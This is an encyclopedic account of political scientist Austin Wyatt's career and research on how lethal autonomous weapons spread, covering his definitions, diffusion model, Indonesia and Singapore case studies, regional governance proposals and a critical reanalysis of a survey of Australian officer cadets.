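# Austin Wyatt: his career and research on autonomous weapons and military AI

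## Education and the theory he built, to 2020

Austin Wyatt is an Australian political scientist who studies how autonomous weapons spread from the states that build them first to everyone else, especially the smaller powers of Southeast Asia. He received his doctorate from the Australian Catholic University in 2020 and worked as a research associate at UNSW Canberra, the University of New South Wales campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy. He left in 2022 for RAND Australia, the local arm of the American policy research organisation, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's biography, *Austin Wyatt*. RAND's *Austin Wyatt* page lists two reports from 2026, one on strategic cooperation on AI and one on how the United States and its allies cooperate on defence requirements.

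Wyatt's first degree was a BA with honours in security and counterterrorism. According to the author note in his later book, he held a New Colombo Plan scholarship, which the Australian government gives to undergraduates for study in the Indo-Pacific, and completed a research internship at KAIST, South Korea's leading science and engineering university. He did the internship in 2016 at David Hyunchul Shim's field robotics centre. In the acknowledgements to his doctoral thesis, *Exploring the Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapon System Diffusion*, Wyatt traces the whole project to advice he received from Shim during his honours research in Korea. The thesis covers lidar and waypoint navigation as well as international relations theory.

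Wyatt's doctoral supervisors at the Australian Catholic University were Mark Chou, Amanda Alexander and Michael Ondaatje. Alexander brought a legal perspective and pressed him to consider how domestic audiences see autonomous weapons, a concern that reappears in his theory. Jai Galliott sat on the panel that confirmed his candidature, and the two published an article together in 2018. The Australian Army Research Centre lists Galliott as director of the UNSW group that Wyatt later joined. The university awarded Wyatt's doctorate summa cum laude and gave him its Vice Chancellor's Award for Excellence in Doctoral Research.

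### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is, roughly, a weapon that can select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Governments have never agreed on a more precise definition, partly because machines have done some of this for decades. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) cites heat-seeking missiles from the 1950s and a US Navy system from the 1960s that intercepts incoming projectiles by itself. It also reports analyst Zachary Kallenborn's complaint that the term is far too broad.

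The rest of the trouble is political, and this interested Wyatt more. In *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, a 2020 article for the US Air Force's Air University, he compared existing definitions and looked at what each would leave out. The US Department of Defense, in a 2012 directive, called a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Wyatt took this as the natural starting point, though he noted that the scholar Heather Roff had objected that "select" and "engage" are open to interpretation. The British Ministry of Defence had adopted a much stricter definition in 2011, which required an autonomous system to understand higher-level intent. Wyatt thought that no definition of that kind could account for the weapons states were actually developing.

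Wyatt's main example is China. In April 2018 it became the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to endorse a ban on using LAWS, and campaigners celebrated. But the Chinese position paper defined LAWS as only those weapons that carry a lethal payload, act without human control throughout a task, cannot be stopped once activated, kill indiscriminately, and learn from their surroundings beyond what humans expect. Hardly any military would want such a weapon. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already forbids indiscriminate weapons, and the ban would not cover anything with an off switch. On Wyatt's reading, China, already a major exporter of drones, endorsed a prohibition that misses much of the market for autonomous military technology.

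Campaign groups define autonomous weapons by the absence of "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed meaning. Wyatt also dislikes their emphasis on lethality, because an armed resupply vehicle or an AI decision aid in a headquarters can lead to deaths even if nobody designed it to kill.

Wyatt's own definition is based on how much independent control a machine has over selecting, acquiring, tracking and attacking a target, which he calls its critical functions. In 2018 he and Galliott had published a working definition of a LAWS as a "weapon delivery platform" that can analyse its environment for itself and "make an active decision whether to fire without human supervision or guidance". They chose the word "platform" to include reusable vehicles, aircraft and gun turrets but exclude disposable munitions.

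This definition is short and usable, but it falls short of what Wyatt asks of others. He wants states to agree on measurable technical standards that separate autonomy from sophisticated automation, and no inspector could measure "an active decision". He seems aware of the problem, since he presents the wording as an early example and concedes, following the legal scholar Chris Jenks, that a turn to technical standards would probably not unblock the UN talks. He also didn't always use this definition. In UNSW's *Ask an expert so just what is a killer robot* (2020), a July interview, he gave a research definition based on meaningful human control, almost word for word the campaigners' wording that he criticises in the article. The definition was still unsettled when Tsagas (2025) surveyed rival attempts in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

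Wyatt opposes a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. He argues in his thesis that the enabling technology is largely civilian software, and that the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliges states to review new weapons before acquiring them. In his view, handing the targeting decision to a machine does not in itself make a weapon unlawful. Yet he grants that the AI of the time could not judge whether civilian harm was proportionate to a military gain, or reliably recognise people whom soldiers may not attack in a fluid ground battle. Supporters of a ban could use both concessions against him. His case then relies mostly on the technology improving, and on the fact that law already restrains how armies use weapons as well as which ones they own.

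### Three levels of autonomy

Wyatt sorts weapons into three grades, building on a scheme from Human Rights Watch. A semi-autonomous weapon, or "human in the loop" system, acts on its own only within limits that people set in advance. His example is MDARS-E, an American robot guard that patrols a fenced site, warns an intruder to turn back, and can then fire pepper balls while it calls human guards. It completed a year-long assessment at an army munitions depot in Nevada in 2005 and went on to guard US nuclear facilities in 2010.

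A supervised weapon, or "human on the loop" system, selects and attacks targets by itself, but a person can stop it. In automatic mode, for example, the close-in gun systems that protect warships detect an incoming threat, alert their supervisor, and fire unless the supervisor overrides them in time.

Wyatt identifies no confirmed example of a fully autonomous weapon. His closest example is the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry turret with a 12.7mm machine gun. A senior engineer at its maker, DoDaam, told the BBC that the company had designed it as fully autonomous and added a supervised mode only after a customer expressed concern, but Wyatt is unsure whether the turret is autonomous or only highly automated.

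The boundaries between these grades are not sharp. Wyatt describes the robot guard as able to engage a person within its assigned area, so his use of "in the loop" requires less human control than readers will expect if they take it to mean that a human approves every shot. The American definition also sets a different boundary for the top grade. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) gives the definition's second sentence, which Wyatt leaves out and which expressly includes human-supervised systems. A warship's close-in gun is therefore an autonomous weapon under the American definition but not under Wyatt's. His statement that no state had acknowledged deploying a fully autonomous weapon depends on his narrower usage.

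### From Horowitz's theory to five variables

To explain how such weapons would spread, Wyatt started from adoption-capacity theory, which the American political scientist Michael Horowitz set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). The theory centres on the demonstration point, when a state first uses or reveals a mature military innovation and its rivals have to respond. Whether a rival can adopt the innovation depends on financial intensity, meaning the resources a state must mobilise, and organisational capital, meaning a military's capacity to change how it works. Financial intensity falls when civilian industry already makes the same components. Few states have aircraft carriers, which demand a great deal of both, while cyber weapons have much lower barriers and spread fast.

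Organisation matters because an innovation includes both equipment and the methods for using it. Britain fielded the first modern tanks, and at the start of the Second World War its basic armoured vehicle technology was about level with Germany's. But British designers built one kind of tank to accompany infantry and a lighter, faster kind based on ideas from naval warfare, while Germany combined tanks with aircraft, radios and logistics in a new way of fighting. Wyatt calls the methods by which a military turns equipment into usable force "operational praxis", a phrase from Adam Grissom's work on military innovation.

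Critics had complained that Horowitz paid too little attention to international norms and to domestic politics and culture. Wyatt met the complaint by grafting on an older organisation theory, from a 1999 article by Goldman and Andres, in which a society's receptiveness to a technology and a military's training and doctrine also count. He ended up with five variables:

1. The security threats a state faces, including piracy and terrorism as well as rival states, and how far they shape what it buys.
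2. Its resources, which cover military spending, the domestic arms industry and the ability to buy weapons abroad.
3. Its organisational capital. This has three parts, all from Horowitz: critical task focus (how a military defines its main job), investment in experiments, and organisational age, on the view that older institutions find change harder.
4. How receptive the domestic audience is to the technology.
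5. Whether its military can develop an operational praxis, or copy somebody else's.

These are hard to measure. Wyatt found no polling on autonomous weapons in Indonesia or Singapore, the two states he chose as cases, so he judged domestic receptiveness from attitudes to American drone strikes, rules for civilian drones and official statements. A more basic problem was that Horowitz's method compares each state with the first mover, and LAWS had no first mover yet. Scholars had mostly applied theories of this kind to history, but Wyatt was applying one to a weapon that did not fully exist.

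He filled the gap by hypothesising that a state that follows the leader will need few resources and a medium level of organisational capital, while the leader will face a medium to high cost. Uncrewed machines don't need some of the costly features that keep a pilot alive, and they can use civilian AI. He cautions that machine learning needs large amounts of task-specific data, such as sensor readings of enemy ships, and that military machines need far more protection against electronic interference than civilian ones. He also explicitly assumes that no effective non-proliferation controls will emerge and that LAWS will not become too complex for smaller states to copy. His case for rapid spread depends heavily on those two assumptions, so someone who expects reliable targeting to stay difficult and secret could accept the five variables and still have reason to doubt the forecast.

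### Four stages, with drones as the precedent

The variables describe one state's capacity. Wyatt also drew up a four-stage model of the whole life of a disruptive innovation, with stages he named foreshock, innovation, response and impact.

In Wyatt's theory, foreshock is the spread of an earlier, similar weapon before the new one arrives. He argues that officials tend to be conservative and judge a new weapon by their experience of the last similar one, so he starts with the armed drone. The United States flew early Predator drones for surveillance in the Balkans, decided in June 2000 to arm them, and carried out the first lethal missile strike from one on 7 October 2001, which Wyatt treats as the armed drone's demonstration point. Within a few months of the strike, the authorities had detained a man over a plot to fly an anthrax-laden remote-controlled aircraft into the House of Commons.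 In less than two years Hezbollah was using surveillance drones from Iran, and by 2018 observers had documented civilian models in the wars in Syria, Iraq, Afghanistan and eastern Ukraine.

Wyatt placed LAWS in the innovation stage, when someone invents a disruptive technology and someone, perhaps a different state, works out the doctrine that makes it worth having. The gap between invention and doctrine can be short, as with armed drones, or last two decades, as with tanks.

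States begin to respond at the demonstration point. A state can adopt the innovation or develop a counter to it. It can also join an alliance against the first mover, side with the first mover, or reassert its neutrality. Only great powers could really choose to adopt the battleship or the aircraft carrier. Wyatt departs from earlier accounts by supposing that LAWS, at least in basic versions, will be cheap enough for much smaller states to adopt early.

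The last stage, impact, depends on that supposition. Wyatt draws on theories of power transition, including Graham Allison's work on the "Thucydides Trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a dominant one. In past transitions, the great powers kept the new weapons to themselves and drew weaker states into their coalitions. If weaker states have their own autonomous weapons, they can act more independently, and a contest between two large powers becomes harder to contain.

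The drone figures support this less clearly than they first appear to. Wyatt writes in one place that more than 80 states can deploy armed drones, and in another that more than 80 have remotely operated aircraft, which is a much weaker claim. He lists five Southeast Asian countries as having bought or built combat drones, then says a few pages later that Myanmar was the only member of ASEAN, the region's main association, to have adopted armed ones. The drones that had spread so quickly were mostly cheap and unarmed. Wyatt partly acknowledges this when he says that the organisational demands look higher if the simple unarmed models are excluded. This pattern fits his point that smaller states will settle for less than the American version, but it is weaker evidence that the lethal version will spread as quickly.

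### Where the United States and China stood

In March 2020, Wyatt published *Charting great power progress toward a lethal autonomous weapon system demonstration point* in *Defence Studies*. In it, he applied the innovation stage to the two leading contenders and divided LAWS into "hardware", the technology, and "software", the doctrine and organisation. He concluded that neither country had reached a demonstration point, but that the race towards one was already affecting world politics.

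The matching chapter of the thesis describes the hardware and software as of 2019. On the hardware side, machines could already move with some independence, most easily in the air and at sea, and could attack a target that a human had designated. The obstacle was identifying the target, because image recognition could recognise vehicles and buildings but could not infer from someone's movements whether they were surrendering or preparing an ambush. On the software side, both countries were exploring teams of humans and machines. Wyatt compared the state of doctrine to that of tank warfare between the world wars, when there were several competing ideas and none had become standard.

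The United States had more funding and a stronger research base. Its 2019 defence budget put US$9.6 billion into programmes related to unmanned and autonomous systems, influenced by the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to preserve its military lead through new technology. Its weak point was civilian cooperation. Google, for example, had withdrawn from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. In China, large technology firms and universities worked closely with the military, and the government aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. But China had less access to the most skilled researchers, and Wyatt thought tight political control would discourage the risky experiments that lead to breakthroughs. He judged that China was behind in significant areas but catching up, so nobody could take an American advantage for granted.

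Wyatt expected the technology to allow limited use in ground war within two decades. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, has since judged that the fully autonomous weapons envisioned for Taiwan's defence are at least five years from fielding. It also warned that optimists often underestimate both the operational and the technical difficulties.

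## The thesis and book on Southeast Asia, 2020 to 2021

In his thesis and the Routledge book that followed it, Wyatt argues that LAWS will spread well beyond the great powers because they cost less to adopt than earlier major innovations. Most research on these weapons focuses on the United States and China, so he thinks it misses how smaller states will use them and how that will affect their neighbours. The book, subtitled *Modern Melians and the Dawn of Robotic Warriors*, came out in November 2021 but is dated 2022.

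Wyatt argues that the new part of an autonomous weapon is its software, which is fed by sensors that civilian industry also makes. The gun or missile is usually an ordinary one. Software is easier to copy than an aircraft carrier, which is hard to build and run, and it is also hard to embargo. Sanctions can keep missile parts and rocket fuel from North Korea, but its hackers could steal code for steering drones and cars from hundreds of civilian companies. Following Horowitz, Wyatt compares AI to the combustion engine because a state can add some AI to equipment it already owns.

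He also loosens the definition of adoption. Indonesia has little use for a stealth drone that can strike another continent, so he would call it a successful adopter if cheaper machines met its own needs, such as patrolling its straits. That is reasonable for a small state, but it makes his forecast easier to satisfy. Wyatt concedes that probably only large, wealthy states can field full LAWS at first. He expects supervised and semi-autonomous weapons to spread quickly, along with uncrewed machines that may carry no weapon. He therefore defends a weaker claim than the one about LAWS in his title.

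### The Melians

Melos was a small island that tried to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta. In the Greek historian Thucydides' account, Athenian envoys ordered it to submit and told its leaders that the strong do what they can while the weak put up with it. Realists, who explain world politics by power, have long treated this exchange as a founding text. Wyatt prefers a postcolonial reading by Tarak Barkawi and Mark Laffey, which focuses on what Athens lost by besieging the island. On this view, a middle power only has to be able to inflict heavy losses on a great power that attacks it, even if it can't win. Singapore's early leaders expressed the same idea when they called their country a poisoned shrimp.

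Wyatt writes that the siege of Melos reached a stalemate and that the Athenians eventually sought terms, but in Thucydides the Melians surrender, and the Athenians kill the men and enslave the women and children. Melos did Athens some harm, and Athens destroyed it anyway. Wyatt's comparison works only if autonomous weapons would make an attack far more damaging to the attacker than Melos could.

Wyatt tries to show how autonomous systems might help Singapore against China. Singapore's navy could never defeat China's, but swarms of cheap armed submarines, or sea mines that attack only Chinese warships, could threaten China's shipping routes through the region. Singapore could also use a network of uncrewed sensors to tell the United States where Chinese ships were going. Wyatt doesn't estimate how many machines Singapore would need or how long they would last against a navy hunting them.

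### Indonesia

Indonesia has the largest economy in Southeast Asia and wants recognition as a rising power, but its armed forces focus mostly on internal security. Wyatt finds its planners preoccupied with separatism, terrorism and piracy. China has drawn some of the navy's attention to external threats. Chinese fishing boats enter waters that Indonesia claims near the Natuna Islands, and in 2016 the navy fired on one. For most of these problems, Indonesia would gain more from cheap surveillance of its coasts and borders than from long-range strike weapons.

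Indonesia's defence budget was about US$9 billion in 2017, second in the region to Singapore's. That was only 0.8% of GDP, and less than the United States planned to spend on unmanned and autonomous systems alone. Four state-owned firms dominate the arms industry and mostly make simpler weapons. In 2016 the head of one, PT Pindad, thought the industry needed five to ten years to produce competitive advanced systems. Indonesia therefore buys abroad. It uses an unusually wide range of suppliers to avoid depending on one, because Britain and the United States have both embargoed it in the past over human rights.

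Organisation is a bigger obstacle than money in Indonesia. Civilian leaders talk of making the country a maritime power, but the army, which dominates the armed forces, holds to a doctrine of guerrilla defence that leaves the navy and air force in supporting roles. The army also has enough political influence that ministers can't easily push it towards equipment it doesn't want. Personnel took about 44% of the defence budget in 2010. In 2018, research, development and procurement together received 15.9%, or roughly US$1.16 billion.

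Wyatt contradicts himself on Indonesian public opinion. A 2014 Pew survey found that 74% of Indonesians opposed American use of drones, and he concludes in his chapter on Indonesia that the public would probably not support autonomous weapons. But when he later compares the two countries, he rates the Indonesian public as receptive. He reasons that there had been little protest against official use of drones and that Indonesian businesses were taking up AI quickly, which are both weak evidence of support for a weapon.

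Indonesia has been better at copying foreign equipment than foreign doctrine. Five years after Indonesia ordered German tanks and infantry vehicles, PT Pindad could offer competitive vehicles, including a medium tank designed with a Turkish firm. In late 2018 the defence ministry's research agency showed a prototype sentry gun that was apparently autonomous under human supervision. Wyatt found little evidence that the armed forces had borrowed foreign doctrine, and he concluded that they could not become an early adopter of full LAWS.

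### Singapore

Singapore became independent in 1965 with a single infantry regiment, whose mostly Malaysian officers it could not trust. It has larger neighbours and no territory to retreat into, so it has always tried to compensate with better technology. It also depends on sea lanes that pirates or terrorists could disrupt. Wyatt sees uses for autonomy in defending harbours, carrying out long patrols and sorting surveillance data on suspected militants.

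Singapore's 2017 defence budget was the region's largest, at US$10.2 billion, or 3.2% of GDP. Its lead is shrinking because Indonesia's economy is growing faster and Singapore's population is ageing. Having fewer young conscripts makes machines more attractive. The state-owned firm Singapore Technologies Engineering sold US$1.68 billion of arms in 2017, mostly in niches such as ammunition and light armoured vehicles, and Singaporean arms makers are known for upgrading foreign equipment. Singapore bought 70% of its imported arms from the United States between 2013 and 2017, and its main uncrewed vehicles came from Israel.

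Singapore's armed forces have a large research establishment, which officials call a fourth service, and have adapted foreign methods before, first from Israel and later from the American style of networked warfare. According to Wyatt, their weakness is hierarchy. New ideas come from the top, officers seldom debate strategy openly, and the forces prefer gradual improvement to disruptive change. He thought public opinion would matter less than in Australia, since the ruling party has long been able to secure defence funding.

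This table gives the ratings and descriptions Wyatt used to compare the two states. It leaves out the security threats, which he discussed separately.

| | Indonesia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Financial capacity | Medium | Medium |
| Domestic arms industry | Low | High |
| Foreign arms purchases | Medium | Medium |
| Main task | Internal security, army-dominated | Deterrence, regional and internal security, technological edge |
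| Investment in experiments | Low | High |
| Organisational age | Little experience of interstate war, weak civilian influence | Hierarchical, but three major restructurings |
| Receptive public | Yes, anticipated | Yes, anticipated |
| Operational praxis | Improving with equipment, little borrowing of doctrine | Strong record of adapting foreign concepts |

Singapore clearly comes out ahead. But Wyatt gives the variables no weights, so nobody could calculate from these ratings what either state would do.

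### What each state would probably do

Wyatt tests the five responses in his model on each state, and a state can combine them. He expects Indonesia, under limited adoption, to buy supervised weapons off the shelf and use them alongside soldiers, chiefly for surveillance and logistics. Singapore could go further. It had already put up three uncrewed watchtowers, which cut the manpower needed by a third, and it planned warships to serve as "motherships" for uncrewed craft by about 2030. He doubts that Singapore would buy armed long-range drones unless it were threatened, because they would alarm its neighbours.

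Wyatt favoured remotely operated drones, including civilian ones, as a counter-innovation for Indonesia. The Chinese-made Mavic Pro cost about one five-thousandth as much as an American Reaper and could fly itself better than early Reapers, though it is not an equivalent weapon. Singapore had a cyber defence organisation with a planned staff of 2,600. Wyatt thought Singapore should use cyber operations and remote-controlled machines to support adoption, because relying on them alone would give up the technological edge it values.

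The other options are diplomatic. Wyatt thought Indonesia's most effective external response would be to balance against the first mover through ASEAN. He thought Indonesia was unlikely to bandwagon, or side with the first mover, and that this was the least likely of Singapore's diplomatic options, because both states need good relations with China and the United States. Singapore has close military ties with the United States, but China is its largest trading partner. Siding openly with China would also revive its neighbours' suspicion of a city with an ethnic Chinese majority. Neutrality suits both states and fits their existing foreign policies.

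Wyatt therefore recommends that Indonesia combine neutrality and regional balancing with a little adoption. He recommends a similar mixture for Singapore, with more adoption, even though the two countries' capacities, as he measured them, are far apart. Their diplomatic habits seem to determine most of his recommendations, while the five variables mainly determine what each country could buy and use.

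### More independence and more danger

Wyatt argues that weaker states would become more independent if they had their own autonomous weapons, which he calls a levelling effect. He expects this to reduce the value of the American security guarantee in Southeast Asia. But it would also work against Singapore, whose security depends on having better technology than its neighbours, because cheap autonomous weapons would let them catch up. Each new advantage would be temporary, and trying to regain it would give the neighbours another reason to arm.

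Accidents are a further danger. In 1991 an automatic gun on the USS Jarrett misidentified a cloud of decoy material as a threat and fired on the USS Missouri. In 2007 a malfunctioning South African anti-aircraft cannon killed nine soldiers. Wyatt worries about similar errors in disputed waters, where two autonomous craft might meet and start shooting, and investigators might never establish why. Governments may also take more risks with a machine than with a crew. Flying a drone over a contested island seems low-risk, but if the other side shoots it down, there is no agreed rule for how the owner should respond.

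He also sees benefits. An Australian comparison found that an MQ-4C surveillance drone covers almost ten square kilometres more per dollar of operating cost than a crewed P-8A aircraft. The Wave Glider, an uncrewed sea vehicle, can watch a stretch of ocean for up to a year. Neighbouring states could share uncrewed patrols more easily than crewed ones, because the craft need less secrecy.

Autonomous weapons could also change power within a state. In discussing Indonesia, Wyatt warns that authoritarian and illiberal governments may want weapons that follow orders without question in internal conflicts. Soldiers may refuse to fire on fellow citizens, and machines would remove that check. The concern is serious in Indonesia, where the army posts personnel alongside civil government down to village level. The thesis covers this point much more briefly than rivalry between states, although Wyatt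 considers internal security Indonesia's most likely use of the weapons. He returned to armies with a domestic role in a 2021 article in *Defence Studies*.

### How cheap is cheap?

In the Air University Press review *The Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Diffusion*, Joshua Goldfarb, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, praises the book's two country studies but questions its economics. He argues that the autonomy may be inexpensive, but a state still needs a weapon or vehicle to put it in. A gun that defends one position is fairly cheap but has only a local effect, while long-range drones and ships that could change the regional balance remain costly.

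Wyatt had already accepted part of this objection. He told UNSW in 2021 that the technologies remained expensive, and in his thesis he recommended modest machines for modest tasks. The objection does little to weaken his forecast that autonomy will spread. It weakens the case for a levelling effect more, because a state that can afford only sentry guns and small drones will not deter China by owning them.

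Later purchases support both men. In February 2025 the Turkish company Baykar agreed with an Indonesian firm, Republikorp, to produce armed drones in Indonesia. That fits Wyatt's prediction that Indonesia would get advanced systems through foreign partners and technology transfer, but the drones are remotely piloted, so they provide little evidence of how fast full LAWS will spread. In October 2025 Singapore launched the first of its warships designed as motherships for uncrewed craft. The craft may be cheap, but the ship is a large crewed vessel that few of Singapore's neighbours could afford.

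Goldfarb also criticises the book as a snapshot of a field that changes very quickly. It appeared before the boom in generative AI. Wyatt acknowledged the change when the two corresponded in March 2025, pointing to AI tools for information warfare that could influence the decisions of a rival's policymakers. In a piece published by Air University Press, Goldfarb judges that the demonstration of lethal autonomy is now very near. The thesis had cited an American military estimate that put it in 2025, and the Belfer Center's forecast for Taiwan is more cautious than either. The budgets and equipment lists in the country chapters have certainly aged, much more than the questions about who controls the army, who pays and who writes the doctrine.

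### Standards in place of a ban

Wyatt told UNSW that a legal ban faced serious practical, political and technical obstacles. Without one, he wanted states to develop common technical and doctrinal standards so that early users would be less likely to attack by mistake or escalate a confrontation. In his thesis, he went further and argued that a pre-emptive ban would no longer work because dozens of governments and private bodies were already developing the underlying technology.

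Supporters of a binding treaty can fairly reply that chemical weapons also rely on civilian industry, and states have outlawed them. A treaty could forbid armies to use certain weapons without controlling every piece of software that might go into one. Wyatt's own examples of machines misfiring faster than people can intervene strengthen the case for firm limits. In 2018 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 120 states that includes Indonesia and Singapore, said that voluntary measures "cannot be a substitute for" a legally binding instrument and called for a moratorium on development in the meantime. Wyatt gives this little weight as evidence of what any one member wants, since the movement had barely mentioned the subject elsewhere. His caution is reasonable, but neither Indonesia nor Singapore had published a national position that contradicted the movement's statement.

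His alternative is a voluntary framework for Southeast Asia. He rejects the East Asia Summit and the ASEAN Regional Forum because China and the United States belong to both and could block agreement. He chooses the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting, which includes only ASEAN states, and proposes that it set up an expert working group. The thesis also draws on *Closing the Capability Gap*, Wyatt and Galliott's article on military modernisation in ASEAN, first published in 2018, to argue that Indonesia would gain from pooling resources with its neighbours.

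The ministers had already agreed on two sets of guidelines that could serve as models, one in 2018 for encounters between military aircraft and one in 2019 for encounters between ships. Both are voluntary, run to only six or seven pages, and borrow definitions and procedures from existing agreements such as the law of the sea. Wyatt wants similar guidelines for uncrewed and autonomous machines, with a shared definition, rules for their use, and an understanding of how to respond when one intrudes or someone destroys it. States could also create a centre to share information, modelled on the one in Singapore that coordinates action against piracy.

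The model has a gap because the existing guidelines apply on the high seas and exclude national territory, while Wyatt's most worrying scenarios involve islands and waters that two states both claim. To persuade governments to accept limits there, he suggests offering them shared technology. Yet he warns elsewhere in the thesis that joint development and training would make it easier for these weapons to reach smaller states and armed groups. Leaving out China and the United States also makes agreement easier, but it leaves their machines uncovered.

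In February 2025 the ASEAN defence ministers issued a joint statement about cooperation on AI in defence. It came from the forum Wyatt had recommended and took the non-binding form he thought the ministers could accept. The statement is general, and much more work would be needed to agree on a common definition or a procedure that two navies could follow when their uncrewed boats meet.

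## Work with Jai Galliott at UNSW Canberra, 2020 to 2021

Wyatt was a research associate in the Values in Defence and Security Technology Group, part of UNSW Canberra's engineering and IT school. The group's director, Jai Galliott, is a former naval officer who writes about the ethics and law of military technology. Wyatt had asked in his thesis whether states could adopt autonomous weapons, and in Canberra he also studied whether soldiers would accept them.

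Galliott had once signed an open letter calling for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons and supported the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition seeking a treaty. He changed his mind in 2015 and later said he regretted contributing to what he called "fearmongering", according to Computerworld's *Killer robot campaign defector to 'embed ethics' in autonomous weapons*. He had come to think that a ban would never happen and that ethicists would do more good by working with the people who design the weapons.

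### Defence money and its critics

In 2019 Galliott and Rain Liivoja, a professor at the University of Queensland, were starting a five-year, $9 million study of the ethical limits that autonomous military systems need. The money came through the Defence Cooperative Research Centre for Trusted Autonomous Systems, a $50 million government initiative launched in 2017. The two universities were also contributing a combined $3.5 million. Galliott and Liivoja planned to survey defence personnel and have ethicists and lawyers work with programmers while systems were being designed. Galliott gave the example of a tank whose cameras detect a "person with weapon". Its designers must decide whether to show the crew a green box or a confidence percentage, and how to keep the crew from shooting at whatever the software suggests.

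In their article on a survey of officer cadets, Galliott and Wyatt acknowledge funding from the same research centre, as well as from the Australian Department of Defence, the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Spitfire Foundation. The Australian Army commissioned their later paper on strategy through its research scheme. None of these acknowledgements links a particular grant to Wyatt's post.

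The $9 million study angered Galliott's former allies. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called it "doomed", because many AI experts thought nobody would ever be able to program ethics and the laws of war into a machine. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at UNSW, told Computerworld that he was "severely disappointed" in his own university for spending so much on this part of the problem. Galliott replied that the backlash came from a small group of "absolute pacifist peaceniks" and that getting involved was more useful than criticising. His reply answers the charge that he shouldn't work with the military but not Wareham's technical objection, although some of his proposals, such as software that recognises an ambulance and alerts a soldier, don't require a machine to make ethical judgements.

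In *Degrees of Defence*, written for the Australian advocacy group SafeGround, Stanley (2025) makes a broader criticism of secrecy in defence-funded university research. Stanley found no central public database of this research and called many grant descriptions vague or heavily redacted. Stanley lists UNSW Canberra among the universities with close defence ties and proposes independent ethics panels and humanitarian impact assessments before projects begin. University leaders defend such partnerships as a source of funding and practical results. The University of Melbourne says its research complies with codes of ethics and Australian law.

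Galliott and Wyatt disclosed their funders and published findings that Defence might not have welcomed, but sponsorship could still have affected which questions they asked. Their recommendations are mostly about how to make soldiers and the public more comfortable with autonomous systems, and much less about when discomfort would be a good reason not to buy one. Sian Troath, a researcher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, traces how trusted autonomous systems became a national defence priority in Australia, and finds that the main themes include trust, ethics, control and keeping ahead of adversaries.

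### Asking 800 cadets

The group surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy about autonomous weapons in early 2019, before Wyatt received his doctorate. Earlier surveys had mostly asked American civilians. In *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), Galliott and Wyatt wrote that they believed theirs was the largest survey of serving military personnel on the subject. They wanted to test an assumption in the literature that soldiers would support autonomous weapons more than civilians.

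Almost all the respondents were between 18 and 24, and about 27% were women. Army cadets made up 45% of the sample, Air Force cadets 33% and Navy midshipmen 22%. The survey asked how willing they would be to deploy in a human-machine team, a unit in which people and robots carry out a combat mission together. It described four kinds of "potentially lethal robots":

1. A human operator has to control every function.
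2. Human operators control the robot, but it can perform some preprogrammed functions by itself.
3. The robot uses preprogrammed "decision making" to determine how to employ force in predefined areas, without direct human oversight.
4. The robot imitates human-level decision making, creates and completes its own tasks in any environment without human input, and learns from its mistakes.

The great majority of cadets were willing or somewhat willing to deploy with the robots in the first two scenarios. Only 27 were unwilling or somewhat unwilling in the first and 49 in the second. In the third, support fell to 51.7%, and the share who were unsure rose from 6.8% to 16.6%. Only 15.8% were fully willing in the third scenario and 13.2% in the fourth, so a small group of enthusiasts hardly distinguished between a robot with preprogrammed limits and one that sets its own tasks.

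Galliott and Wyatt were struck that anyone objected to the first two robots, because Australian forces already used comparable equipment, such as remotely controlled turrets on armoured vehicles. They concluded that the idea of a lethal robot makes some people uneasy whatever the robot does, and recommended factual training to dispel myths. But one of their examples, the Phalanx gun on warships, is a supervised weapon, so it isn't comparable to the first two robots.

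None of the survey's four scenarios clearly describes a supervised weapon. The scenarios go from operators in control to no direct oversight. This gap matters because, in their later Army paper, Wyatt and Galliott identify supervised weapons as the main category that militaries were publicly developing.

### Did a majority refuse?

Galliott and Wyatt write that the fourth scenario was the only one in which a majority would not deploy. In their conclusion they call this "a significant majority" who would be unwilling to serve beside fully autonomous weapons. They don't state the overall percentage in the text, but they give the share of each service that was unwilling or somewhat unwilling. Weighting those shares by the size of each service in the sample gives the overall percentage.

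| Service | Share of sample | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 45% | 48.2% | 21.7 points |
| Air Force | 33% | 50.0% | 16.5 points |
| Navy | 22% | 41.9% | 9.2 points |
| All respondents | 100% | | 47.4% |

The total is slightly less than half. No other weighting would produce a majority, because even the most reluctant service reached only 50%. The figures also conflict with the statement that Army cadets showed the most opposition in all four scenarios, since the Air Force figure is higher in the fourth.

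Galliott and Wyatt may have counted undecided cadets with the unwilling ones. In a note on the third scenario, they combine the two groups of Army cadets and report that almost 52% "expressed discomfort". The same method would very probably give a majority in the fourth scenario too, but that majority would include cadets who had not refused. The Canberra Times' *The robot warriors defence trainees are unwilling to serve with* nevertheless reported that most trainee officers were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. It also reported that 80% of them gave safety as their main reason, but the survey had asked respondents to rate the importance of each risk separately.

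The wording of the scenarios matters as much as the numbers. About half the cadets refused to work with a robot that creates its own tasks in any environment. No army had such a machine, which is far more independent than most weapons in the debate and closer to the extreme Chinese definition that Wyatt had criticised. A slim majority would accept the third robot, which Galliott and Wyatt treat as roughly semi-autonomous. But that robot can use force without direct human oversight. Many people would call it an autonomous weapon, it arguably meets the American definition, and many campaigners want to ban it.

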